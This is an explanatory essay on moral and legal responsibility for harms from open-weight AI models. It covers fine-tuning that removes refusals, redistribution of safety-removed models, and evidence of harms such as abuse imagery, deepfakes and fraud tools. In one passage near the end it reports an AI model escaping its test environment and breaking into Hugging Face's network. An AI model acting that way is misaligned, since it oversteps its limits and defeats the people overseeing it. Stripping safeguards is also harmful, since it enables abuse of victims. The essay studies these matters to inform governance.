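# Who is responsible for preventing harm from open-weight AI models

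## Open-weight models and two kinds of responsibility

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Z.AI, among others, have released such models, and companies, researchers and amateurs alter them and pass them on. Sometimes an altered copy causes harm. Many people may have contributed to that harm, most of whom meant well and don't know each other. Punishing the person who did the damage, if there is one, still leaves the model available. Who then has a duty to prevent the next harm is a question for law and moral philosophy, and philosophers were debating a version of it well before language models existed.

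### What publishing the weights allows

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. To train the model, the developer repeatedly feeds it text, measures how far off its guesses about the next word are, and adjusts the weights slightly. The weights encode everything the model can do, including what it declines to do. A trained refusal to write a fraudulent letter is not stored separately from the rest, so anyone who can change the weights can change the refusal.

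Companies that sell access to a model usually keep the model file on their own machines, and customers send text and get text back. This lets the developer watch for misuse, limit how much a customer sends, close an account, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model altogether. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all these powers over a copy once someone downloads it. Whoever holds the copy can train it further on new data (fine-tuning), merge it with another model, compress it to run on cheaper machines, and give the result to someone else, all without the developer's permission and possibly without its knowledge.

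Two OpenAI releases show the difference. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but it could not have withdrawn the existing copies. Developers also often run a separate program that screens requests and answers, but someone who has the weights can run the model without it.

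In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call release one-directional because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards. Even a repaired version helps only where people choose to install it. They also prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source", because most of these releases leave out the training data and process.

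Developers know all this and have reasons for publishing anyway. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) list wider access, easier customisation and local use among the distinctive properties of open weights, along with the inability to withdraw the weights or monitor their use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats this list. It is hard to get the attractive properties without the others. A hospital that may not send records outside its walls can use an open model because nobody outside can see what the hospital does with it, and a fraudster can use one for the same reason.

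### Six roles and two invented cases

Between the release of a model and a harm, people can play six roles:

- The **developer** trains the base model and publishes its weights.
- A **modifier** makes a derivative that behaves differently, usually by fine-tuning.
- A **redistributor** repackages an existing model, most often by compressing it for ordinary computers, without meaning to change its behaviour.
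- A **host** runs the platform from which other people download models.
- An **application builder** puts a model inside a product.
- A **user** makes the requests and acts on the answers.

Upstream means nearer to the developer, and downstream nearer to the user. One person or firm can hold several roles at once.

In the fraud case, a laboratory trains a general model to refuse requests for help with deception, then releases it. A hobbyist who writes dark fiction is frustrated that the model breaks character when it plays villains, so he fine-tunes a copy to stay in character whatever the plot requires, and uploads it. A volunteer compresses the hobbyist's version to run on a home computer. A platform hosts both files. A small firm wants a cheap model that talks freely, and builds a chat application on the compressed version. One of the firm's customers uses the application to commit romance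 fraud by courting strangers online under a false name, with the model writing the messages, and asking them for money.

The customer needed no technical skill to get past the laboratory's safeguards, because somebody else had already removed them. Tse and colleagues regard this as the usual danger. They sort potential misusers into four tiers, from ordinary users up to actors with a developer's own resources, and think that the interaction between tiers matters more than any single tier. Somebody capable strips the safeguards once and re-releases the result, and after that anyone can run it. (With the very largest models the hobbyist would struggle, since tuning and running them takes serious computing power. The laboratory's model here is a smaller one.)

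In the clinic case, the model loses its caution about medicines by accident. When someone asks the laboratory's original model about a dose, it asks what else they take and tells them to ring a pharmacist. A software firm downloads the model from a platform and fine-tunes it on several thousand polite, accurate replies to patients' everyday questions, so that its answers are short and friendly. The fine-tuning unintentionally removes the caution as well. A clinic then builds the tuned model into its website. A patient asks whether she can take a common painkiller on top of her usual tablets, gets a brief, friendly yes, and ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. The software firm is the modifier, the clinic is the application builder, and the patient is both the user and the person hurt.

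The patient is fictional, but Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on benign, commonly used datasets can degrade a model's safety training. Casper and colleagues list benign fine-tuning among the changes that can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe when released.

### Looking back and looking forward

"Who is responsible?" can mean "who must answer for what happened?" or "whose job is it to prevent this?" *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) separates the two by point of view. Backward-looking responsibility concerns an event viewed as already done, and can mean blame or an obligation to explain oneself or to repair and compensate. Forward-looking responsibility concerns an event viewed as still open, and is an obligation to see to it that some state of affairs comes about.

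Suppose a driver speeds through a junction near a school and knocks down a cyclist. He is to blame, and a court makes him pay and takes away his licence, but it does not become his job to rebuild the junction. That job belonged to the council before the accident and still does, even if the engineers followed every standard and no official has done anything wrong. So the person to blame for a past harm can be different from the body in charge of the road. Van de Poel and Sand use neighbourhood traffic to make a further point, that a resident with no authority over the roads may decide to take on the job herself, by organising the neighbours or standing for the council, although nobody could have demanded it of her.

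The two kinds of responsibility often occur together. A captain is in charge of a ship's safety, so people hold the captain accountable for a wreck. But responsibility for past harm can involve more than blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a customer who slips in a shop and breaks a vase. Few people would blame him, but most would say he owes the shopkeeper something. The injured patient in the clinic case might have a similar claim even if nobody deserves blame.

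Forward-looking responsibility has its own requirements, which Van de Poel and Sand take from the political philosopher Robert Goodin. To see to an outcome, a person must be satisfied that some process is at work to bring it about, check on that process from time to time, and step in when it stops working. The director of a transport company does this by hiring qualified drivers and making sure that mechanics inspect the vehicles. The director has still fulfilled this responsibility if a storm then blows a bus off the road and passengers are hurt.

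Open weights pose a problem for this account. In van de Poel and Sand's view, it is fair to assign someone a forward-looking responsibility only if that person knows of a workable process and can monitor it and intervene in it well enough to secure the result in normal circumstances. A developer gives up the ability to monitor and intervene when it releases a model's weights. The laboratory in the fraud case might therefore seem to have no forward-looking responsibility for what happens to its model.

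That seems too quick. The laboratory had full control until it chose to give it up, so it could at least have had duties about whether and how to release the model. Van de Poel and Sand also accept that people may sometimes have an obligation to acquire control they lack. They think the case for such an obligation grows with the seriousness of the situation, the person's special ability to help, and the person's existing connection to the problem. The worry does show that a duty to "prevent misuse of the model" is too large for any one participant to fulfil, so a workable duty has to be narrower.

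### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in government. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson still thought individuals could be responsible, and he preferred to judge each official by what they had caused and how voluntarily they had acted. He thought that blaming whoever sits at the top, or the institution as a whole, distorted the idea of responsibility.

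Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her analysis of how the problem arises at four levels. Firms produce software without any one person making all the decisions. Separate groups of engineers write different parts of it and borrow other parts from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, and all of it runs on hardware that can itself fail.

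A classic example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists the causes that the investigators Leveson and Turner found, including software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. Any one of these failings alone might not have killed anyone.

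Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning complicates responsibility because a firm that builds on a pre-trained model uses a component that many people have already worked on. Some of the blame for a harm may lie with the model's maker if it failed to say what the model was fit for, but the blame shifts if the firm ignored what the maker said. Cooper and colleagues treat tracing such harms as a technical job that people can learn to do. They were writing in 2022 about models such as BERT, which a large company trains and smaller ones adapt, and the chain of companies involved has since grown longer. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models more often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable.

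Thompson's officials all work for one government, but the hobbyist, the volunteer and the small firm in the fraud case are strangers with no common employer or shared plan. This weakens the remedy that Thompson came to favour. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson 2014) proposes that after a disaster an independent inquiry should separate individual errors from defects in the organisation, and that particular people should then oversee the organisation's structure, so that next time everyone knows whom to blame. Thompson admits it is ironic to address the problem of too many hands by adding more. A government department can appoint such an overseer, but it is much less clear who, other than a legislature, could appoint one for a chain of people who have never met.

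### What "no one is individually culpable" covers

On most accounts, a person is to blame for an outcome only if their action helped cause it, they could have known it might, and they acted freely. The fraudster meets all three conditions, and the number of other people in the chain does not excuse him. A hobbyist who advertised his model to fraudsters would also be culpable, as would a firm that knew what its customer was doing and kept accepting his subscription.

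The claim that no one is individually culpable is therefore narrow. In the fraud case, it covers only the risk that remains after the fraudster has gone to prison. The compressed model is still on the platform and on other people's disks, and someone else will foreseeably use it in the same way. The people upstream did not know this fraudster, and no one yet knows who the next will be. In the clinic case, there may be no wrongdoer even at the start, because the laboratory's model was cautious, the firm's training examples were harmless, and the patient asked a sensible question. Someone could argue that the firm was careless not to test the model's caution again after tuning it, but that is contestable.

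Thompson gives some support to the objection that people make this claim too soon. He argues that much depends on how one describes the outcome. Investigators may find nobody who caused an oil spill, yet still be able to identify who skipped the usual precautions at the well. Likewise, even if nobody upstream can be said to have caused the romance frauds, it may be quite useful to ask who gave paying strangers access, without any screening, to a model tuned never to break character. Thompson also gives little weight to the excuse that nobody could have foreseen a particular act, because some patterns of fault are so common that a competent person should expect them.

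Pleading that the harm would have happened anyway also doesn't settle much. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case in which three people, unaware of each other, each pour a substance into a lake, and two portions are enough to poison it. Each can truthfully say that the lake would have died without his portion, but it still seems natural to hold all three responsible. The hobbyist is in a better position than the polluters because publishing a model for fiction, unlike pouring poison into a lake, has a decent purpose, but people disagree about how much better.

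Thompson thinks this kind of scrutiny has a limit, because even after everyone has received the blame they deserve, the damage done by a large failure is greater than the sum of the individual faults. He warns that if responsibility stopped there, probably nobody would do anything about the remaining damage. Some philosophers, including Iris Marion Young, hold that contributing to a harmful structure is enough to give a person a share in the duty to change it. Others base that duty on fault or on the power to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) also raises the question of whether the people concerned have an obligation to form a group when no existing group could put things right, which closely fits the fraud case.

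## How released models are modified, copied and deployed

The hobbyist, the volunteer and the software firm in the two cases are invented, but many thousands of people do the same things, mostly through Hugging Face, a company whose website lets anyone upload or download models. *Spanner* (2026) reports that the site held 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, 441,895 of them labelled as text generators. The rest do other jobs, such as making images, transcribing speech or sorting documents. Each model is stored in a repository, a folder with a public page where the uploader can state what the model does, which licence covers it and which earlier model it came from. Researchers have pieced together most of the chain from developer to user by collecting these pages in bulk, so their research has gaps and mistakes where uploaders left pages blank or filled them in wrongly.

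### Release and hosting

Most uploaded models get very little use. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half have fewer than 200 downloads, and that the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. The company may have misstated the number of models in the second claim. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) attribute the same 49.6% to 2,875 models, which are all those that ranked in the top 200 in at least one week between June 2020 and August 2025. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, so the company probably took its figure from their study. Even by the study's count, about one model in 650 accounts for half of all downloads.

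The base models come from a small number of developers. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama models. Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and similar adaptations grew even faster, from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Constellation Research, quoting a 2026 Hugging Face report, puts the number of Qwen derivatives at 151,448, with another 180 to 210 added each day. Alibaba's decisions about how to train refusals are therefore the starting point for more new derivatives than any other developer's, as Meta's were in the second half of 2024.

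Researchers count model downloads in different ways. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model file, including requests from automatic software tests. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day and leave out models with fewer than 200 downloads. For most of their popularity measures, they also ignore downloads of models more than a year old, because old programs keep fetching models that nobody really uses. They count 2.2 billion downloads across the platform in just over five years. Lambert and Brand give 2.04 billion in one place and over 3 billion in another, for only 1,500 models and in less than half the time. The two studies' totals can't sensibly be compared.

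Download counts can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and then serve it to a million customers. Lambert and Brand describe a very large model, released in December 2025, that by January was handling 27% of the open-model traffic they could see on a service that passes requests to models in the cloud. Its downloads did not rise to match. Download counts are a fair guide to which models are spreading, but they are a poor measure of how many people use a model and don't show what people use it for.

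### Modification

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, linked 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to their recorded parents, forming family trees. One tree, which begins with an IBM language model, contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model has eighteen direct descendants, of which thirteen are compressed copies and five are fine-tuned versions. The other 128 models in the tree all descend from two of the fine-tuned versions. Compressed copies usually have no descendants, presumably because people run them and don't train them further.

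Many model families are wide and shallow. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 fine-tuning links from a parent to a child, 40,922 chains of two links and 10,965 chains of three. Since each child in this count has a single parent, about a fifth of the fine-tuned models have a recorded grandparent and about 6% a recorded great-grandparent. A few lines of descent run for nearly 40 generations. Longpre and colleagues found that, among the most popular models, 7% of downloads went to models that had been derived at least twice. So the fraud case, with one modifier between the laboratory and the volunteer, is closer to the usual pattern than a chain of ten strangers would be.

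The people who publish these models are often private individuals. According to Longpre and colleagues, companies' models accounted for 69% of downloads up to 2022 and 37% in 2025, while the share for unaffiliated users' models rose from 17% to 39%. The researchers also had to decide whether to credit downloads of a derivative to its maker or to the base model's developer. They think either choice is valid and credit the base model's developer in only some of their analyses. Anyone assigning responsibility for a derivative faces the same choice.

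Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same data as Laufer and colleagues and found that fine-tuned models mostly keep their parent's task. Nearly all descendants of a text generator, for example, also generate text. A model's task label therefore doesn't indicate whether fine-tuning has made it more willing to help with fraud.

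All these trees are incomplete, because a model's parent is whatever the uploader says it is. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, and Cebrian found about the same for models that handle both images and text. Some of these models really have no parent, but their pages don't show which. Comparing weights can sometimes settle whether one model descends from another. *modelDNA* cites at least ten papers since 2024 that found signs of ancestry surviving fine-tuning, merging and compression. It also treats falsely linking two models as a worse error than missing a real link, which seems right if someone might be sued for damages because of the result.

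Information about a model also gets lost as others modify it, and licence terms tend to loosen. A model card is the document that describes a model's uses, limits and risks. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives' cards contain wording that marks them as automatically generated. In the clinic case, the laboratory might have written a full page on why nobody should rely on its model for doses. The software firm could easily leave that page out of its own card, which may be the only one the clinic reads.

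### Deliberate removal of safeguards

Some people modify models to remove their refusals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) identified 3,471 original safety-removed models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges with other models and 178 training datasets. Researchers searched the site for 55 terms used to advertise such models and went through everything that 15 known makers had uploaded. They then used an AI model to sort the 17,727 repositories they found, 30% of which it rejected as false hits.

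At least 1,055 accounts made the originals. Of these, 61% published only one model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the total. Uploads of originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after November 2025, when a program that automates the work became popular.

10a Labs admits that this count has a serious weakness because one AI model classified the repositories in a single pass and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It is therefore unknown how many models with safeguards removed it missed, or how many ordinary models it included. If it was wrong about one in ten of the repositories it accepted, the true total would be lower by more than a thousand. The search also covered only Hugging Face, and it counted repositories, so the same weights uploaded twice count twice.

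Other researchers have reported different numbers. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts in September 2025. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin et al., 2025) says the biggest barrier to studying such models is finding them at scale. Its method started from a small set of known examples and, according to 10a Labs, identified 11,000. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counts only models with one particular label for safety removal, and reports more than 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

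Timing explains part of the difference, since Sokhansanj stopped collecting data before the surge and saw growth slowing in the summer of 2025. Definitions matter at least as much. Sokhansanj's search terms include "roleplay", which people also use for models whose refusals haven't been weakened, and the study kept doubtful cases and counted originals and copies together. 10a Labs counts a model as an original only if somebody intentionally changed its safety behaviour. The hobbyist's model in the fraud case would probably turn up in Sokhansanj's search, because he would describe it as a role-play model. It might not meet 10a Labs' definition, since he only wanted his villains to stay in character, but the fraudster could use it either way.

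A label doesn't prove how a model behaves, so Sokhansanj also tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 prompts on subjects such as election disinformation and criminal instruction. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the unsafe requests on average and the modified ones with 80.0%. (10a Labs, citing a preprint of the study, gives 74.1% for the modified models.) Size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as models five times larger. The 20 modified models were a small sample of the 8,608, and the selection favoured large, recent ones. Partial answers also counted as compliance, and a compliant answer could still be useless. But the gap is wide enough to show that the labels on at least these models reflect a real difference in behaviour.

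People want these models for various reasons. WYSU quotes the head of an AI security company, who says the models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a researcher who thinks police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. The developer of a removal program objects on principle to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. Some users want pornography. A modifier's motive is relevant to how much they are to blame, but it can't be determined from the number of repositories.

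Safety-removed models are a small share of the models on Hugging Face. 10a Labs found 12,182 of them, counting originals, copies and merges, which is about 3% of the 441,895 text generators on the platform in November 2026. A rough check on Qwen gives a similar share, as 10a Labs' percentages imply some 3,700 safety-removed Qwen repositories, or about 2.5% of the Qwen derivatives that Hugging Face counted. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) counted 2,556,240 models of all kinds on 3 February 2026. Safety-removed models are only about 0.5% of that total, but most of the models in it don't generate text and never had refusals to remove.

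Downloads are also evidence that only a minority of people who modify models deliberately remove their safeguards. All the models in Sokhansanj's study together had 43.1 million downloads, compared with 38.4 million for one popular Qwen model. It is less clear how reassuring this is, because a fraudster needs only one model that works.

### Safeguards weakened by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it to, as with the software firm in the clinic case. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, both trained to refuse harmful requests, on ordinary datasets of harmless instructions and answers (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). Afterwards both models complied with more harmful requests, although the increase was smaller than when the training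 examples were themselves harmful. Both models are now long out of date, but Tse and colleagues and Casper and colleagues were still warning of the problem in 2026.

None of the counts above can capture models whose safeguards were weakened by accident, because the searches rely largely on what uploaders write, and an uploader who doesn't know about the change won't mention it. There could be many such models. Laufer and colleagues recorded 191,072 fine-tuning links by mid-2025. If just one in fifty of those fine-tunes, a purely illustrative figure, had weakened a safeguard by accident, the accidental cases would outnumber the 3,471 deliberate originals. However, many fine-tuned models are classifiers or speech recognisers with no refusals to lose, and a model with slightly weaker safeguards is less dangerous than one that refuses nothing.

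The only sure way to find out how tuning changes a model is to test it before and after. The firm in the clinic case could have done that in an afternoon with a few dozen questions about doses. A researcher testing every model on the platform would have to run hundreds of thousands of them, with different questions for a medical assistant than for a homework tutor.

### Repackaging

Longpre and colleagues found that the average downloaded model grew from 0.8 billion parameters in 2023 to more than 20 billion in 2025, while the median hardly changed. Large models in their original form don't fit on most home computers, so redistributors shrink them by storing each weight less precisely, which usually reduces quality only slightly. Three organisations that specialise in repackaging accounted for more than 22% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Constellation Research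 quotes Hugging Face as saying that the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, is a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions of other people's models.

10a Labs counted at least 1,011 accounts that repackage safety-removed models. Only 24% of the makers also repackage, and there is no sign that the two groups coordinate. The repackagers take what the makers have published. Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the copies are spread very unevenly. One maker's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the 8,164 copies, and without that maker the average falls to 1.9.

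Three accounts produced 52% of the copies of safety-removed models, and they seem to have chosen models in different ways. The largest runs a public request system, so other people help decide what it converts. The second selected models whose descriptions contained words associated with safety removal, so its operator must have known what they were choosing. The third has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, of which 10a Labs identified 364 as copies of safety-removed ones. Its operator may never have checked what they were converting.

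Sokhansanj found a similar concentration in downloads. Five accounts had 60.6% of downloads, and one large repackager alone had 21.5%. The article's abstract mistakenly attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts. That would be about 65 accounts, and the top 20 already had 86%.

Taking down an original model does not remove the copies that other people hold. If Hugging Face deleted the hobbyist's upload in the fraud case, the volunteer's compressed version would still be available, and that is the version the chat firm uses. In a real example, the second-largest repackager's profile and models, including 936 copies of safety-removed models, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had finished collecting data. 10a Labs says these models persist in copies elsewhere, but does not say how many of the 936 can still be downloaded.

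Some copies are in registries that Hugging Face doesn't control, and others are on private disks that no platform can reach. A popular model will almost certainly remain available after its original is removed, but an obscure one that nobody repackaged may well disappear from public view.

Because of this concentration, 10a Labs points out, a change at a few repackaging accounts would affect more of the supply than the same effort spent on the more than one thousand makers. The effect might not last, because the big redistributors owe their position to semi-automated conversion and well-organised request systems, which other volunteers could presumably build too.

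### Applications

Most people use a program built around a model and never handle the model file. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to a model with its safeguards removed. General chatbots made up 37% of them, security tools 16% and document-processing programs 16%.

Builders published about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began some months before automation increased the supply of safety-removed models, so the extra supply can't have started it. The rise coincided with the growth of a registry from which a programmer can install a model with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention that registry, and 30% run on one family of models that it offers ready to install. 10a Labs concludes that builders use whatever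 is easy to install, and that the number of available models matters less. If that is correct, the volunteer who compressed the hobbyist's model did more to make it available to the fraudster than his small technical contribution suggests.

Some builders are established businesses. 10a Labs describes a company that sells access to AI models and commissioned a well-known maker to produce one for it with the safeguards removed. The company built a product on that model and released it to the same network of volunteers that handles hobbyists' work, who produced 73 repackaged versions. The company therefore falls into at least two of the six roles.

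The same report classes 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning someone designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classes the other 1,232 as ambiguous and none as harmless, even though about 260 applications process documents. The warning about a single unchecked classifier also applies to these labels.

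A malicious purpose also doesn't prove malicious use. GitHub users can star a project to mark their interest, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each, which suggests that many have hardly any users. Conversely, an application in the ambiguous group can do a lot of damage. The chat program in the fraud case would belong in that group, because the firm that built it only wanted a model that talks freely.

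## What harms have been traced to modified models

Counts of models and applications don't show whether anyone was harmed. To trace a harm to a modified model, an investigator must show that the harm happened, that an AI model produced it, and that someone had altered that model's published weights. Few manage all three, because police and charities often meet victims without learning which model the offender used, and researchers who study the models can rarely see how people use them.

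### Synthetic child sexual abuse material

The evidence is strongest for child sexual abuse imagery, and most of it comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts can legally view such material. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that in 2025 analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of abuse. Girls appeared in 97% of the images for which analysts recorded a sex.

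Some AI-generated images of child sexual abuse depict real children. Analysts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the scene never took place. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) describes a woman it calls Olivia, now in her twenties, whose abuser photographed her as a small child. Offenders have since trained models on those photographs and offered the models online for free.

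The Olivia models are evidence of modification as well as harm, because each is an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes what a base model produces and can't be used without that model. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, analysts counted 202 custom models, some trained to reproduce the likenesses of identified victims. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, says it has blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse imagery.

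It is much less certain how many of the 8,029 items came from such models, because the IWF does not break the total down by tool. It calls open-source models offenders' "tool of choice", partly because of conversations its analysts see between offenders. On some dark-web forums, members warn against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, which they fear could identify them, and certain forums ban anyone who tries to use one. This is good evidence about the cautious offenders on those forums, but people who advertise imagery on ordinary websites may be less careful, and the IWF does not say what they use. Some files contain a record of the models that made them, but that record is not always preserved.

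Published growth rates for AI-generated child sexual abuse material in 2025 differ widely because they are based on different counts. The IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the rise in items at 14%. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) uses the number of reports containing such material, which rose from 193 to 491. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the item total includes all those videos, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to under 4,600.

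It seems unlikely that offenders made fewer images. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that its video count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, and its image count presumably does too. It also notes that many more open-source video models became available in 2025. The timing suggests that these models contributed to the rise in videos, but the IWF has not matched the videos to the models.

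Children also report imagery of themselves to the IWF. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports in which a child believed at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to its *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. The fakes could have come from a modified model, a commercial app or ordinary photo-editing software, and a child usually could not tell which.

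### Sexual deepfakes of real people

Researchers know far more about the models used to make deepfakes of adults than about the images themselves. Hawkins and colleagues collected the public records of every model on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", a tag that nearly always marks a model meant to produce lifelike pictures of a real person. They found 34,439 models, which were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Most subjects of the hundred most popular models were actors or musicians, but the full set included a model of a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Half of the 2,804 people who uploaded these models had published only one, while one person had published 975.

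The researchers examined 15,349 variants of the Stable Diffusion and Flux families of open image models on Civitai and Hugging Face. They identified by hand 2,083 variants that seemed intended to depict real people, and 96% of these depicted women. None of the model cards they examined mentioned the subject's consent.

These are certainly modified open-weight models, but what people did with them has to be inferred. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, and they judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. About 15% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and fewer than 1% had "nude" or "nsfw". Of the 2,083 variants labelled by hand, 257 were also classed as sexual, usually because the subject performs in adult films. These figures probably understate the sexual use, since Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people on its pages, which gives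 uploaders a reason to hide a sexual purpose. Download counts don't show how many images were made, because someone who downloads a model might generate none or thousands.

In the fraud case, the hobbyist weakened a restraint that the laboratory had trained into its model. Most of the people who modified models on Civitai instead added one person's likeness to a model that didn't have it. The developer's decisions still seem to have mattered. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then 44% of the Flux adapters uploaded to Civitai were for deepfakes. Hawkins and colleagues think that Flux's better quality and the low cost of adapting it explain the jump.

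Reports of cases with known victims usually don't identify the model. The IWF reports that 20 girls aged 11 to 17 in Spain came forward in 2023 as victims of "nudify" apps. In South Korea in 2024, people circulated thousands of deepfakes through networks that covered more than 200 schools, universities and even the military. The victims and many of the offenders are known in both countries, but the IWF does not say which models the offenders' tools relied on or whether anyone had modified them. People who use such an app see only its interface, so they may not know which model it runs on or whether it was modified.

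### Fraud and cybercrime

*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the most detailed study of criminal uses of safety-removed language models, counts 11,598 "uncensored" models. The researchers checked 84 of them at random and confirmed that all were uncensored, so the total is a fair count of models that will produce harmful text. However, it overstates how many models were deliberately altered, because 8,647 are compressed copies and some never had safeguards to remove. The most downloaded, with nearly 20 million downloads, is a base model that the French company Mistral released without safeguards. GPT-J, an older model that also appears in the study, was released without them too.

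The researchers then used settings pages, user discussions and network traffic to identify 52 web applications that ran on at least one of these models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers also found 229 applications on GitHub. Two security specialists reviewed these by hand and judged 14 of them (6%) malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs, which used an AI classifier, put the share at 25%. The two teams searched at different times and defined "malicious" differently, but the gap is a reason to be careful with the higher figure.

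Evidence from criminals themselves is scarcer. Of 16,106 listings on three underground forums, 32 referred to these models by name. Twenty promoted applications, including one called WormGPT whose seller said it ran on GPT-J. In the other 12, experienced users helped newcomers set up their own models. Searching by name would miss any listing that hid which model it used, so there may be many more.

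The listings show that some criminals want these models, sell access to them and recommend them to each other, but they don't show any victims. The study concentrates on sexual role-play, sexual storytelling, hacking and malicious code, not fraud. A romance fraud like the one in the fraud case is plausible, but the study does not document one.

The chain from modified model to harm is closer to complete for one application in the study, Muah.AI, a sexual role-play service with over 14,000 active users. It offered two models under its own names, which the researchers matched to compressed versions of well-known uncensored models. The news site 404 Media had reported that hacked data from the service contained prompts describing child sexual abuse. The case involves a modifier, a redistributor, an application builder and users with a plainly harmful purpose. But subscribers could also choose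 closed models such as GPT-4, and the study doesn't establish which model answered those prompts.

Threat reports from 2026 describe real attacks, but where the model is known, it is closed. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, cites a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, in which AI did almost all of the work. The attackers used Claude, Anthropic's closed model. The report also describes a July 2026 incident in which an AI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* attributes the attack to OpenAI models acting autonomously, and says that Hugging Face fought it off partly by using open-weight models.

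In Booz Allen's third example, suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in mid-August. The report doesn't name a model, and it gives no evidence of whether the actors were using an open-weight one, modified or not.

### Severe cyber and biological harm

For the most serious harms, such as disabling a hospital network or helping someone make a biological weapon, the evidence is mostly tests and forecasts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

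AISI ran two sorts of test. The first gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems a data analyst might solve to work for a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the leading closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. In the second test, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

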